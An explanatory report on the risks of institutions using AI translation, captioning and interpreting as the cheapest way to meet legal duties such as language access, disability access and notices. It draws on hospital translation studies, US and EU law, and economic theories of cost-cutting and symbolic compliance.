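# Risks of using AI mainly to meet legal service duties at the lowest cost

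## Which legal duties are being met with AI, and what do they require?

A legal service duty is a legal requirement to provide a service, such as an interpreter for a patient, captions for a deaf student, a website that a blind customer can use, or a written explanation of why a bank refused a loan. Hospitals, governments, schools and firms all have such duties, often without any money to pay for them. AI can now produce a version of most of these services at almost no cost. That may be a large gain for people who previously got nothing. But people may be worse off if an institution replaces a service that worked with the cheap version, and the institution can still truthfully tell a regulator that the service exists.

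Suppose a parent who reads Somali and very little English is taking a child home from hospital with a sheet that lists the medicines to give and the symptoms that should prompt a call. Such sheets are frequently available only in English, according to *Evaluating human in the loop strategies* (2025), a paper on hospital translation. Professional translation costs roughly 10 to 30 cents a word, based on price ranges from Californian health plans, providers and vendors in *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (Haynes, 2026), so a 240-word sheet would cost between $24 and $72. Time is the harder problem, because the family is leaving this afternoon. Professional translation commonly takes several days, according to *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025), while machine translation takes seconds.

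Martos and colleagues divided 34 instruction sheets issued by Seattle Children's Hospital into 148 sections and had each translated by professionals and by Microsoft's Azure AI Translator. Professional translators then graded the results without knowing which was which. In Somali, 136 of the machine-translated sections (92%) contained a clinically impactful error, meaning one that the graders judged likely to delay care, impair care or harm the patient, compared with 19 of the human-translated sections (13%). In Spanish, the machine and human translations each had 10 such sections. One error, in one of the four languages tested, turned a warning to check the position of a child's feeding tube into a warning about a "test tube". Another left out a sentence about taking rescue medication. A parent may notice clumsy wording but can't tell from the translation alone that a sentence is missing.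 The study dates from September 2025 and stronger models have come out since, but a hospital would have to test them in Somali to know whether they solve the problem.

The duties that institutions now meet with AI fall into four kinds: language services, disability access, notices and disclosures, and individual assessment or review.

### Language services

The official US term for people who speak English less than "very well" is limited English proficiency (LEP). According to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), about 28.5 million people had LEP in 2024. The definition in federal health regulations also covers reading and writing, so a parent who speaks easily with a nurse may still be entitled to help with written discharge instructions.

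Two statutes matter most, and their requirements have diverged. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. It does not mention language, but the Supreme Court applied it to language in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974). For decades, federal agencies treated a failure to provide language help as discriminatory in effect, whatever the intent. In 2001 the Court ruled that private individuals could not sue over effects alone. In the Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), the Attorney General directed agencies to stop relying on effects altogether. The memorandum also encourages them to consider offering services only in English where the law allows, and using AI and machine translation to save money.

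The Justice Department removed the effects provisions from its Title VI rules in a December 2025 notice in the Federal Register (2025). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced the same change on July 23, 2026, and the Education Department published its version in the Federal Register (2026) a day later. Under the government's current reading, an English-only office violates Title VI only if it uses language to discriminate intentionally by national origin.

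Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform, is more demanding. According to *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025), it covers "virtually all entities operating in the health care system". Its regulations require a hospital to take reasonable steps to provide meaningful access to each person with LEP whom it serves or is likely to affect directly. In a letter to health organisations, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), HHS explained that the help must be free, accurate and timely, and must protect the patient's privacy and independence in making decisions. A federal court struck down parts of these regulations in October 2025, but only to the extent that they concerned gender identity, and the Federal Register (2026) notice of that decision confirms that the other provisions remain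 in force. The July 2026 change applies only to Title VI, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. The hospital in the Somali case therefore has an explicit duty to provide meaningful access, while a city licensing office may have little more than a duty not to discriminate on purpose, unless a state law or the rules of a particular programme add to it.

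The EU has a narrower but firmer duty in criminal justice. A 2010 directive gives suspects the right to interpretation and to translation of essential documents, and both must be good enough to keep the proceedings fair.

### Disability access

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) requires state and local governments, and businesses open to the public, to communicate effectively with people who have disabilities. A government body must communicate with them as effectively as it does with everyone else. Depending on the person and the occasion, this could require a sign language interpreter, live captions, braille or a document that a screen reader can read aloud. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act puts similar duties on anyone who takes federal money, and the Section 1557 regulations repeat them for health care. The Attorney General's memorandum on the official-English policy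 expressly preserves the duty to communicate effectively with people with disabilities.

The ADA also created the telephone relay system, through which deaf people and people with speech disabilities make calls. The law requires "functional equivalence", meaning that a relay call must work the way a hearing person's call would.

The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025, covers more of private business than any US regulation does. It applies to online shops, consumer banking, e-books, ticketing and smartphones, among other things. It exempts the smallest service firms, and other businesses can argue that meeting a requirement would be a disproportionate burden.

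### Notices and disclosures

Some legal duties require giving people information they need in order to act. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a US lender that turns down a completed application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific principal reasons or say how to obtain them. Telling applicants that they did not reach the lender's qualifying score does not count as a reason. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive goes further by letting borrowers who were assessed by automated means ask for a clear explanation and for a person to review the decision.

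Section 1557 also requires a hospital to attach a notice to its discharge papers saying that free language help is available. The notice must be in English and at least the 15 languages that people with LEP in the state most commonly speak. If Somali is one of them, the parent may go home with one paragraph in Somali offering help and two pages of instructions in English.

### Individual assessment or review

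Some laws entitle a person to have somebody consider their individual case. The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, the main US special-education law, requires schools to evaluate each child who may have a disability. A team that includes the parents then writes an individualized education program, which sets measurable yearly goals and lists the services needed to reach them. The Supreme Court held in 2017 that the plan must be reasonably calculated to let the child make progress appropriate to the child's circumstances. In England, local authorities draw up similar education, health and care plans under the Children and Families Act 2014.

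Software can easily fill in every required heading, but a completed document is poor evidence that anyone has thought about the child. The kinds of duty also overlap. A school must generally give parents written notice of changes to the child's plan in their own language, so one letter may have to be a proper notice, a proper translation and the product of a proper assessment.

### Results and technical standards

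Most of these duties specify a result. "Meaningful access", "effective communication" and "functional equivalence" all describe what the person should be able to do, and none sets an error rate. Other duties specify a technical standard that an inspector can check item by item. The best known is WCAG, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. At the level most laws adopt, the contrast ratio between ordinary text and its background must be at least 4.5 to 1. US rules from 2024 apply WCAG to the websites of state and local governments and of HHS-funded bodies, although in May 2026 HHS (2026) gave its funding recipients another year to comply. US regulations still specify only the result for a private shop's website.

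A result standard leaves an institution room to argue. Youdelman and de Kervor explain that HHS judges complaints case by case, gives particular weight to the importance of the programme and of the communication, and may consider how effective the provider's procedures are. A hospital could say that an instant translation is a reasonable step because Somali-speaking families used to receive English sheets and translators need days. That argument has some merit, but the rule requires help that is both accurate and timely, and judging by the Seattle figures, machine translation is only timely. A human interpreter could also go through the sheet by telephone, at about $2 to $5 a minute on Haynes's figures. This would be quick and reasonably cheap, but the parent would have no written translation to consult during the night.

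Technical standards rule out much of the argument that a cheap tool is good enough, but they cover only what somebody thought to specify. The Section 1557 regulations, for example, require posted notices in at least 20-point sans serif type and video interpreting without lags or blurred images, yet they set no numerical limit on mistranslations. They do require interpreters and translators to have demonstrated proficiency and follow professional ethics, and a qualified human to review machine translation of critical text. These requirements considerably weaken the case for a cheap tool in health care. Meeting WCAG also takes judgment, because a text description must serve the same purpose as the image, and a program can confirm that a description exists far more easily than it can tell whether the description would help anyone.

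### How the tools work

A dedicated translation model such as Azure's learns from a very large number of sentences paired with their translations. It converts an English sentence into numbers that represent each word in context, then generates the Somali sentence piece by piece, choosing a likely next piece based on the English and the Somali it has already produced. It therefore tends to do best in languages with a lot of paired text. Seattle Children's had 1,917 professionally translated documents in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese to use as extra training material, but the vendor had not enabled extra training for Somali. The lack of extra training cannot fully explain the Somali results, because bilingual staff who compared small samples found that the extra material improved only the Vietnamese translations.

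A large language model is trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large general collection, and it translates when a user asks it to. It can also follow instructions about reading level or preferred medical terms. Its typical error is to add fluent sentences that have no counterpart in the original. The hospital's informatics leaders preferred the dedicated translation model because they feared this error.

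Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns speech into text. The software divides the recording into short slices and computes the most probable sequence of words. Background noise, overlapping voices, unfamiliar accents and rare drug names make it less reliable. Captions can come directly from its output.

AI interpreting usually chains these parts together. In the sequence Haynes describes, speech recognition transcribes what the doctor said, a translation model or large language model translates the text into the patient's language, and a synthetic voice reads it out. A mistake early in the chain carries through to the later steps. If recognition and translation each handled 95 sentences in 100 correctly, and their errors were independent, only about 90 would be correct after both steps. Some newer models go directly from speech to speech, which removes the hand-over between parts but may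 also leave no written text for a checker to review.

A translator can correct a discharge sheet before the parent receives it, but Haynes notes that interpreting happens live and leaves no time for review. Some vendors record sessions and audit them afterwards, which may help later patients. Unlike someone reading a sheet, the people in the room can ask again when an answer makes no sense, but this only helps if the error is noticeable.

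### Minimum-cost adoption

Minimum-cost adoption means adopting AI mainly because it is the cheapest way to claim compliance. Outsiders can rarely see an institution's motives, but they can check its tender documents, test reports and staffing budgets for three signs: it chose the tool on price, did not test quality in the languages or user groups it serves, and cut human provision at the same time. Any one of these may have an innocent explanation, since every public buyer considers price, for example, but an innocent explanation is much less likely when all three occur together.

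Health organisations in the early Californian trials that Haynes reviewed concentrated on low-risk material, such as appointment instructions and preventive care reminders, and tested AI tools as support for human translators and interpreters. But the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) lists overreliance on machine translation among the recurring problems in federally funded services, alongside the use of family members and children as interpreters.

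Institutions can use the same tool and fall into different patterns. Seattle Children's tested its translation software on real instructions in its four most common languages other than English, and 33 of the 34 machine-translated Somali sheets contained at least one clinically impactful error. Given those results, a hospital could use the software for Spanish drafts that a translator then checks, and keep professional translators for Somali. Another hospital could buy the same licence, briefly check the Spanish, switch on every language and cancel its translation contract.

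## Why do institutions look for the cheapest way to comply?

A hospital is not allowed to charge the Somali-speaking parent for a translated discharge sheet, and often nobody else pays the hospital for it. A legal duty that comes without money to cover its cost is called an unfunded mandate. The term comes from American arguments about federalism. Until the 1970s, the federal government mostly used grants to get states and cities to do what it wanted. It then relied increasingly on orders and penalties. State and local officials, later joined by business groups, lobbied for relief, which led to the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995.

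### What the 1995 Act covers

The U.S. Code defines a federal mandate as a provision that "would impose an enforceable duty" on a state, local or tribal government or on the private sector, or that cuts the money authorised to help pay for an earlier duty. A mandate is unfunded unless the legislation also covers its estimated direct costs. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act allows unfunded mandates but requires the Congressional Budget Office to estimate their cost when a committee sends a bill forward. It also lets members of Congress object formally if the cost to governments exceeds a threshold, which was $99 million a year in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (2023).

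This review does not cover most legal service duties. *Exclusions* (2024), in the U.S. Code, exempts from the Act any provision that "establishes or enforces any statutory rights that prohibit discrimination" by race, national origin, disability or several other characteristics. Title VI, the ADA, Section 504 and Section 1557 all contain such rights. The Act's definition of a mandate also leaves out most conditions on federal funding, which excludes special-education law. Many of these statutes are older than the Act, which generally does not cover mandates that already existed. The exclusions therefore matter most for newer duties, such as Section 1557 and the 2024 rules on accessible websites. The Act does not require agencies to estimate the cost of such rules, though they may do so for other reasons.

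Congress deliberately excluded civil rights laws from the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act. The Senate committee's report, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (2020), noted that opponents of equal rights had relied on states' rights arguments, which Congress had rejected. Complying with an exempt duty is still mandatory and costs money.

Scholars and officials have disagreed about whether a condition attached to a grant is a mandate. In 1984 a federal advisory commission on relations between levels of government said it was not, because a state could refuse the grant. Ten years later the commission decided that this overlooked how dependent states had become on the money. Hospitals could likewise escape many of their access duties by giving up Medicare and other federal funds, but this would ruin most of them. For hospitals, the broader meaning of "unfunded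 mandate", any legal duty without money to cover it, is more useful than the Act's definition.

The Act's rules for estimating costs also assume that governments and firms will take "all reasonable steps" to reduce the cost of a mandate while following recognised professional standards. Looking for a cheaper translation is therefore not a sign of bad faith, but it becomes a problem when the saving comes from dropping those standards.

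### Special education: a promise of 40%

Congress passed the law that became the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act in 1975. The estimate at the time was that educating a child with a disability cost about twice as much as educating another child, so the extra cost roughly equaled average spending per pupil. Congress said the federal government would pay up to 40% of that average. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) Funding* (2026), federal money has fallen short of that level every year. In 2025 it was 10.2% of average spending per pupil, about a quarter of the 40% level.

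The Department of Education's *Special Education Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* puts the 2025 federal share at $1,786 per child, against average spending of $17,442 per pupil. A 40% share would have been $6,977, which is about $5,200 more per child, or roughly $41 billion a year for the 7.9 million children served. The department's request for 2027 would set a record in dollars but cover only 10.0% of average spending per pupil, because that spending is rising too.

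States and school districts pay the rest. With limited exceptions, they also may not spend less on special education than they did the year before, so a district that is short of money has to raise more or save elsewhere. Minnesota asked whether a district could reduce its special-education spending after saving money by consolidating bus routes. The Education Department replied that greater efficiency alone was not a valid reason. By the same logic, a district that uses AI to draft children's plans could not simply move the savings to another budget. But it may spend less when special-education staff retire or leave voluntarily, so it could leave their posts empty and expect software to do their work.

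Staff have their own reasons to want the software. In one state report that the department cites, nearly 70% of special-education teachers spent more than a fifth of their day on paperwork.

Despite the shortfall, the law has reached millions of children, so an underfunded mandate can evidently achieve wide coverage. But the number of children served is weak evidence of how well schools serve them.

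### Emergency care: a duty to treat with no payment attached

The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 (EMTALA) requires hospital emergency departments to examine anyone who comes in and to stabilise emergency conditions whether or not the patient can pay. The Act provides no money for this. *Strategies for Sustaining Emergency Care in the United States* (Abir, Briscombe and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study funded by an emergency medicine policy group, estimates that emergency physicians never receive 20% of the payments they are due, a loss of about $5.9 billion a year. That figure includes underpayment by insurers as well as treatment of people without insurance, so EMTALA is responsible for only part of it.

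Enforcement has been light. Zuabi, Weiss and Langdorf (2016), in *Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) 2002-15*, found that federal officials carried out 6,035 investigations between 2004 and 2015 and confirmed violations in 2,436 of them. Even counting from 2002, only 192 cases ended in a financial settlement, and the average hospital settlement was $33,435. Hospital fines come to about $2,500 per confirmed violation. None of the published settlements mentioned a hospital losing its federal funding, the most severe penalty available.

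### Four ways of responding

Institutions usually respond to an unfunded mandate in one or more of four ways, and EMTALA has produced examples of all of them.

In 30 of the 192 settlements, a hospital had allegedly turned patients away because of their insurance or finances. The total number of such cases is unknown, because investigations begin with a complaint and many patients who are turned away may not know they can file one.

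Until November 2003, a hospital's list of on-call doctors had to include every specialty on its medical staff. The amended rule required only a list that reasonably met the community's needs, so a hospital could comply with fewer specialists available. According to Zuabi and colleagues, surgical subspecialists "very quickly" began to disappear from the lists, although some specialists had already been refusing on-call work to avoid unpaid cases. Section 1557's standard for language help, "reasonable steps", similarly leaves institutions room to provide less.

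**Shifting costs.** Hospitals without specialists on call sent patients to public and university hospitals, which bore the expense. Providers may also try to recover losses from patients with better insurance. Emergency physicians receive an average of $384.54 a visit from in-network commercial insurers and $83.32 from Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, according to ACEP Now's *RAND Report Highlights Policy Changes Needed to Sustain Emergency Medicine*. The gap shows which patients a hospital can least afford to lose, but it does not prove that one group subsidises the other, since public programmes set their own rates. In language services, the burden may fall on the family when a relative has to interpret.

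Institutions can also respond to the cost of a legal duty by cutting other services. *Emergency Medicine Reimagined* (2026) reports that rural hospitals have closed under the pressure of unpaid care. This response is the hardest to measure because a hospital rarely closes for a single reason.

AI makes minimal compliance much cheaper. It lets hospitals that could not afford translators offer some form of translation in dozens of languages, but it also means that hospitals already paying for translators can stop using them.

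### What human language help costs

Written translation costs 10 to 30 cents a word, and telephone interpreting costs $2 to $5 a minute. A hospital may also need video interpreting, which typically costs more than telephone interpreting, or an on-site interpreter, which Haynes prices at about $45 to $150 or more an hour, with a minimum charge.

Twenty minutes of telephone interpreting therefore costs $40 to $100. An emergency physician receives a similar amount for a Medicaid visit, $83.32 on average, although the hospital bills separately for its part of the care. Health plans in California's Medicaid programme reimburse providers for interpreting during patients' visits, so those providers are under less pressure to economise than if nobody reimbursed them.

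Vendors told Haynes that AI-assisted work could cut costs by 50% to 70%, depending on the material and the quality checks it needs. If that is right, 30% to 50% of the cost remains because people are expensive even when they only check the work, so the largest saving comes from having no one check it.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital owes patients 10,000 translated sheets a year, each 243 words long. At 20 cents a word, human translation costs $486,000. If the hospital cares only about money, it will pay for translation only when the expected penalty for providing none is larger than that. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the cost of being caught, including legal fees and the work of putting things right. If that cost is $2 million, the hospital will pay for translation only if the chance of being caught is above 24.3% a year.

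The EMTALA record suggests that this condition is hard to meet. The hospital would have to expect about 15 average EMTALA fines a year before human translation became the cheaper choice, while the whole country averaged 14 settlements a year. Language cases follow different rules and could cost more, but an institution is unlikely to spend half a million dollars a year just to avoid penalties on this scale.

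Now suppose that unchecked AI can translate all the sheets for $5,000. Hospital A is large and closely watched, and its expected penalty for providing no translation is $1 million a year. Hospital B attracts few complaints, and its expected penalty is $100,000. The table shows each hospital's cheapest choice and what that choice costs per year, including any expected penalty.

| Situation | Hospital A | Hospital B |
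|---|---|---|
| AI does not exist | Human translation, $486,000 | No translation, $100,000 |
| Regulators treat AI as equal to human translation | AI, $5,000 | AI, $5,000 |
| Regulators treat AI as no translation | Human translation, $486,000 | No translation, $100,000 |
| AI carries half the penalty for no translation | Human translation, $486,000 | AI, $55,000 |

When regulators cannot tell AI from human translation, or do not try, both hospitals choose AI. Hospital B's patients get translations they did not have before, but Hospital A's patients get worse ones than the professional translations they used to receive. A regulator that counted only whether patients received a translated sheet would record an improvement at B and no change at A.

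If regulators treat AI as worthless, Hospital A keeps its translators but Hospital B goes back to providing nothing. A partial penalty for using AI can keep the translators at A and still make AI worthwhile for B. But a small change in the penalty can undo this. If A's expected penalty for providing nothing were $900,000 instead of $1 million, half of it plus the cost of the software would be $455,000, and A would switch to AI.

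Hospitals could also have people check AI drafts, which would cost roughly $146,000 to $243,000 on the vendors' figures. If regulators accepted the result as equal to human translation, Hospital A would choose it over full human translation in every row where it now pays translators. Hospital B would not, because providing nothing costs it less. The Section 1557 rules already require a qualified person to check machine translation of critical text, but this affects the calculation only if someone enforces it. Expected penalties can also fall without any change in technology, as they probably have for city offices since the Justice Department told agencies to stop relying on discriminatory effects.

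One hospital can use AI both to replace paid translation and to translate for patients who previously got nothing in their language. It may have been paying for Spanish translation while sending Somali-speaking families home with English sheets. Judging by the Seattle study, Spanish-speaking families would lose little if machine translation replaced paid translation. Somali-speaking families would lose a great deal from the same replacement, and might not gain even if machine translation replaced the English sheets. Whether the overall change is good depends on what patients were getting before, as well as on the quality of the AI.

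### Where the model goes wrong

Hospitals' compliance with EMTALA shows that they consider more than cost. Fines came to about $2,500 for each confirmed violation, so if fines were all that mattered, hospitals would have turned uninsured patients away whenever treatment cost more than that. Some did, but Abir and colleagues describe emergency departments as one of the few places in American health care where people get treatment regardless of their ability to pay.

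Professional ethics explain part of the difference. Zuabi and colleagues also note that EMTALA's requirements quickly became national standards of practice, so patients can cite them in malpractice suits against doctors. A translation error that injures a child could cost a hospital far more than any regulator's fine. Managers may also fear losing Medicare funding more than the low probability warrants. These pressures raise the expected cost of bad service, and a fuller version of the model would include them.

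Reputation can have the same effect if people hear about the failure. Staff may also resist the cheapest option, for example by continuing to call an interpreter after the hospital has bought an AI tool. But staff do not always push for better service. The specialists who refused on-call work protected their own time and income but left emergency patients with less care.

These restraints are probably weaker for translation than for emergency care. A doctor who turns away a patient in labour can see what is likely to happen to her, but a manager who switches on Somali translation usually cannot read it and may never hear from the family that relied on it.

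## What do theories of incentives and compliance predict about quality?

Hospitals A and B had three options: human translation, AI or no translation. Real managers also make many smaller choices, such as how long a translator may spend on a sheet, whether anyone checks the drug names, and how many languages to test before switching on a tool. Each choice can save a little money and make the sheet a little worse without breaking any rule. Economists and sociologists have studied such choices in settings unrelated to AI, including prisons, schools, ambulance services and personnel departments. Their theories predict which parts of a service will get worse, and the evidence from those settings gives some idea of how far to trust the predictions.

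### Who keeps the savings

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) asks when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a contractor. Hart and colleagues start from the fact that no contract can describe every aspect of quality. When a contractor works to cut costs, some of the cuts will lower quality in ways the contract doesn't forbid. The contractor keeps the savings, while the public bears the loss of quality. They also note that any regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract, so the theory applies to legal service duties too. Here, the Section 1557 rules are the contract and the hospital is the contractor.

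Suppose an institution puts effort *e*, measured in money, into cutting costs. This saves *c(e)* but reduces quality for users by an amount worth *b(e)*. If the institution keeps the savings and ignores the users' loss, it maximises *c(e)* − *e*, so it keeps cutting until one more dollar of effort saves exactly one dollar, where *c′(e)* = 1. The efficient level also counts the users' loss, so it satisfies *c′(e)* − *b′(e)* = 1. Whenever cuts damage quality, the institution therefore cuts costs more than is efficient.

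Suppose that effort *e* saves the institution *c(e)* = 20√*e* and loses its users *b(e)* = 12√*e*, with everything in thousands of dollars a year. The institution increases its effort until *c′(e)* = 10/√*e* = 1, which gives *e* = 100. It saves $200,000 a year and spends $100,000 on effort, for a net gain of $100,000, but its users lose $120,000. The efficient level of effort takes the users' losses into account, so 10/√*e* − 6/√*e* = 1 and *e* = 16, or $16,000 a year.

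| Who chooses | Effort | Saving | Saving minus effort | Loss to users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public manager | 4 | 40 | 36 | 24 | +12 |
| Someone who counts every cost and benefit | 16 | 80 | 64 | 48 | +16 |
| Institution that keeps the savings | 100 | 200 | 100 | 120 | −20 |

Going from 16 to 100 earns the institution another 36 and costs users another 72. (Hart and colleagues assume that later cuts do at least as much damage per unit of effort as earlier ones. The example uses a simpler curve, but the answers hold because savings minus damage still grow more and more slowly.)

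The public manager in the table makes the opposite mistake and cuts too little. She needs the government's approval for every change, so she has to bargain over the saving minus the damage, and gets at most half of it. If the government could easily replace her, she would get even less and make even fewer savings. She does better than the contractor here only because cuts are so damaging. If they did no damage, the contractor's choice of 100 would be right, and the public manager would stop at 25.

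This is why Hart and colleagues favour private firms for refuse collection, where a poorly trained crew does little harm, and for weapons, where the buyer can specify how a weapon must perform. They reach the opposite conclusion about maximum-security prisons because it is very hard to specify when a guard may use force. By the same reasoning, a hospital can safely economise on appointment reminders but not on instructions for a feeding tube.

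An unfunded duty makes the problem worse in one respect. In the model, a contractor that improves quality can renegotiate the price with the government and receive about half the value of the improvement. A hospital can't do this, because nobody pays it more for a better discharge sheet.

AI also makes savings almost effortless. If saving takes no effort, a hospital will cut as long as there is anything left to save, and the result depends on whether the savings are worth more than the damage. Hart and colleagues assume that they are, though they acknowledge that a firm that failed to train its prison guards could do more harm than it saved. Replacing the translators of discharge sheets with AI could do the same. At 20 cents a word, translating a 240-word sheet costs $48. If a serious mistake costs the family and the health system $10,000, replacing the translator is a net loss once it causes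 about one extra serious mistake in every 200 sheets.

Outsourced hospital cleaning in England is a good test of the theory because hospitals can see what they pay for cleaning but cannot see bacteria. In *Cheap and Dirty*, Elkomy, Cookson and Jones (2019) studied hospital trusts, the bodies that run England's public hospitals. They measured patients' health by rates of MRSA, an infection that resists many antibiotics. Trusts that used contractors paid less for cleaning but had dirtier hospitals and higher infection rates. The analysis adjusts for differences between trusts and for changes over time that affected them all. However, some trusts may have outsourced cleaning while making other cuts, which could account for part of the difference.

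Hart and colleagues had thinner evidence on prisons. Private prisons cost perhaps 10% less, mainly because they paid guards less. Over 15 months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons, although the prisons may have kept records differently. At an immigration detention centre in New Jersey, the contractor won the work with a low bid that assumed low wages, then hired former warehouse guards, which the contract turned out to allow. The company also gave its guards less training than the contract required, and the government did too little to enforce that requirement. When the detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

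### What gets measured

Quality can also fall when nobody is trying to cut costs. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs in which an employer can measure some tasks but not others. One example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect what the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989 a school in South Carolina caught a teacher giving her students the test answers to improve her performance rating.

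Workers have limited attention, and a bonus draws it towards the task that earns the bonus. Suppose a unit of the measured task is worth *B₁* to the employer, a unit of the unmeasured task is worth *B₂*, and each extra unit of measured work displaces *k* units of unmeasured work. If the measurement is accurate, the best bonus per unit of measured work is *B₁* − *kB₂*. If *B₁* is 10, *B₂* is 8 and *k* is 0.5, the best bonus is 6 rather than 10. If *B₂* is instead 12 and *k* is 1, the best bonus is −2, so any positive bonus does more harm than good.

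Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that an employer should pay a flat wage with no bonus in the extreme case where the job is worthless without the unmeasured part and every hour spent on the measured part leaves an hour less for the rest. They use this to explain why contracts for home renovation rarely include penalties for delay, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. A commercial buyer can specify and check the quality of the work, but a homeowner who penalised delay might get a quick, bad job.

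A translated discharge sheet is close to the extreme case, because a fast translation is of little use if it gives the wrong dose. A hospital board or regulator can easily count sheets, languages and minutes, but counting errors requires a qualified translator for each language.

The best evidence on both cost-cutting and measurement comes from ambulances in Stockholm, where private firms and a public provider worked side by side. The firms received a fixed annual payment that barely depended on how many patients they saw. Crews had to be ready to leave within 90 seconds of an emergency call, and the county could fine a firm whose crews were too slow, but no fine depended on what happened to the patients. Dispatchers usually sent the nearest ambulance, whoever owned it. *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) therefore compares patients who called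 from the same residential block, an area of about 190 by 140 metres, where the kind of ambulance they got depended mostly on which vehicle happened to be free and nearby.

Private ambulance crews responded 8% faster and reached patients 7% faster. But patients who got a private ambulance were 1.4% more likely to die within three years, an increase of 0.42 percentage points from a baseline of 31%. This comes to about 420 extra deaths among each year's patients. Knutsson and Tyrefors conservatively value the loss at a quarter of the ambulance service's total cost, considerably more than outsourcing saved. The firms seem to have saved money on staff through longer hours, more overtime, more temporary workers and less training.

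This study is close to a randomised trial and strongly supports both theories. It also shows that the damage from cost-cutting can exceed the savings, a possibility Hart and colleagues ruled out by assumption. But the firms in it were run for profit, and Knutsson and Tyrefors note that it provides no evidence about non-profit providers, which include many hospitals.

### Services that users cannot judge

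Economists call a service a credence good if its users cannot judge its quality even after receiving it, an idea Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. A customer can judge a shirt before buying it and a restaurant after eating there, but may never find out whether a car repair was needed. Similarly, a patient can tell how fast an ambulance came but not whether the crew was right to leave him at home.

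A patient who cannot read the English original cannot judge the translation, even after seeing the outcome. If the Somali-speaking parent's child gets worse at home, the parent cannot tell whether the illness or a wrong instruction is the cause.

Sellers of credence goods are usually experts, such as mechanics or surgeons, who could exploit the customer's ignorance. With machine translation, the hospital often knows no more than the patient or parent about whether the translation is accurate, so quality can fall without anyone being dishonest. Unlike patients and parents, the hospital can pay to test the translations, as Seattle Children's did.

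The Stockholm results on diagnosis fit this theory well. Private crews left 32% more patients at home than public crews did. They also recorded fewer cardiovascular conditions and rated their patients as less seriously ill, although the two groups of patients were alike beforehand. Knutsson and Tyrefors found no difference between private and public crews for cardiac arrest, which is hard to misdiagnose.

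Some services required by law are easier to judge than others. A blind customer soon discovers that a website's checkout button doesn't work. A deaf student will notice captions that make no sense, but not a wrong word that fits the sentence. An applicant refused a loan has almost no way to check whether the bank's stated reason was the real one. If the theory is right, institutions will receive more complaints about broken websites than about mistranslated instructions, even if the mistranslations do more harm. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a translation service is good.

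### When having a policy counts as obeying the law

Regulators and courts could check quality on the user's behalf, but research by the sociologist Lauren Edelman gives reasons to doubt that they will look closely. Edelman studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination without making clear what employers had to do. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and anti-discrimination policies. Many of these did little to reduce discrimination, because managers carried on as before or the new offices had no real authority. This is an example of symbolic compliance, which means adopting visible signs of obeying a law, whatever their effect on the people it protects.

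Prison accreditation had a similar weakness. According to Hart and colleagues, the American Correctional Association's 463 standards for adult prisons typically required a written policy on each subject but usually did not specify what the policy should contain.

Edelman also argued that lawyers and judges gradually come to accept an organisation's own structures as evidence of compliance, so organisations shape what the law means in practice. She called this legal endogeneity. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. It looked for cases in which a judge took the existence of a policy or procedure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, without seriously examining whether it worked.

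Such deference became more common over time. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, report that it appeared in 20% to 30% of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, it rose from none before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. In one appeal, the judges held a hospital employee's failure to use the grievance procedure against him, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". Another court accepted a harassment policy that required an employee to complain first to her supervisor, the man she was accusing.

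By Krieger and colleagues' estimates, an employee's odds of winning anything fell by about two-thirds for each structure the judge deferred to. One such structure would lower an even chance of winning to one in four. Deference hurt the employee almost as much as a finding that the employer's structure was adequate.

Judges may sometimes have cited a policy to justify a decision they had already made, and the study cannot show how often. But the effect was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It was also just as large in a type of ruling where judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favour. Neither result fits the idea that pro-employer judges were simply using policies as an excuse.

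Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when plaintiffs lacked clout and when the judges had to rule on something they could not observe. Both conditions would apply to a dispute over a mistranslated discharge sheet. The hospital could produce a language policy, a vendor contract and a log of sheets in 40 languages, while the parent would have one sheet and perhaps no lawyer. However, the civil rights statutes in the study did not explicitly require any particular structure, whereas Section 1557 has a rule on human review, so an investigator can ask whether that review took place.

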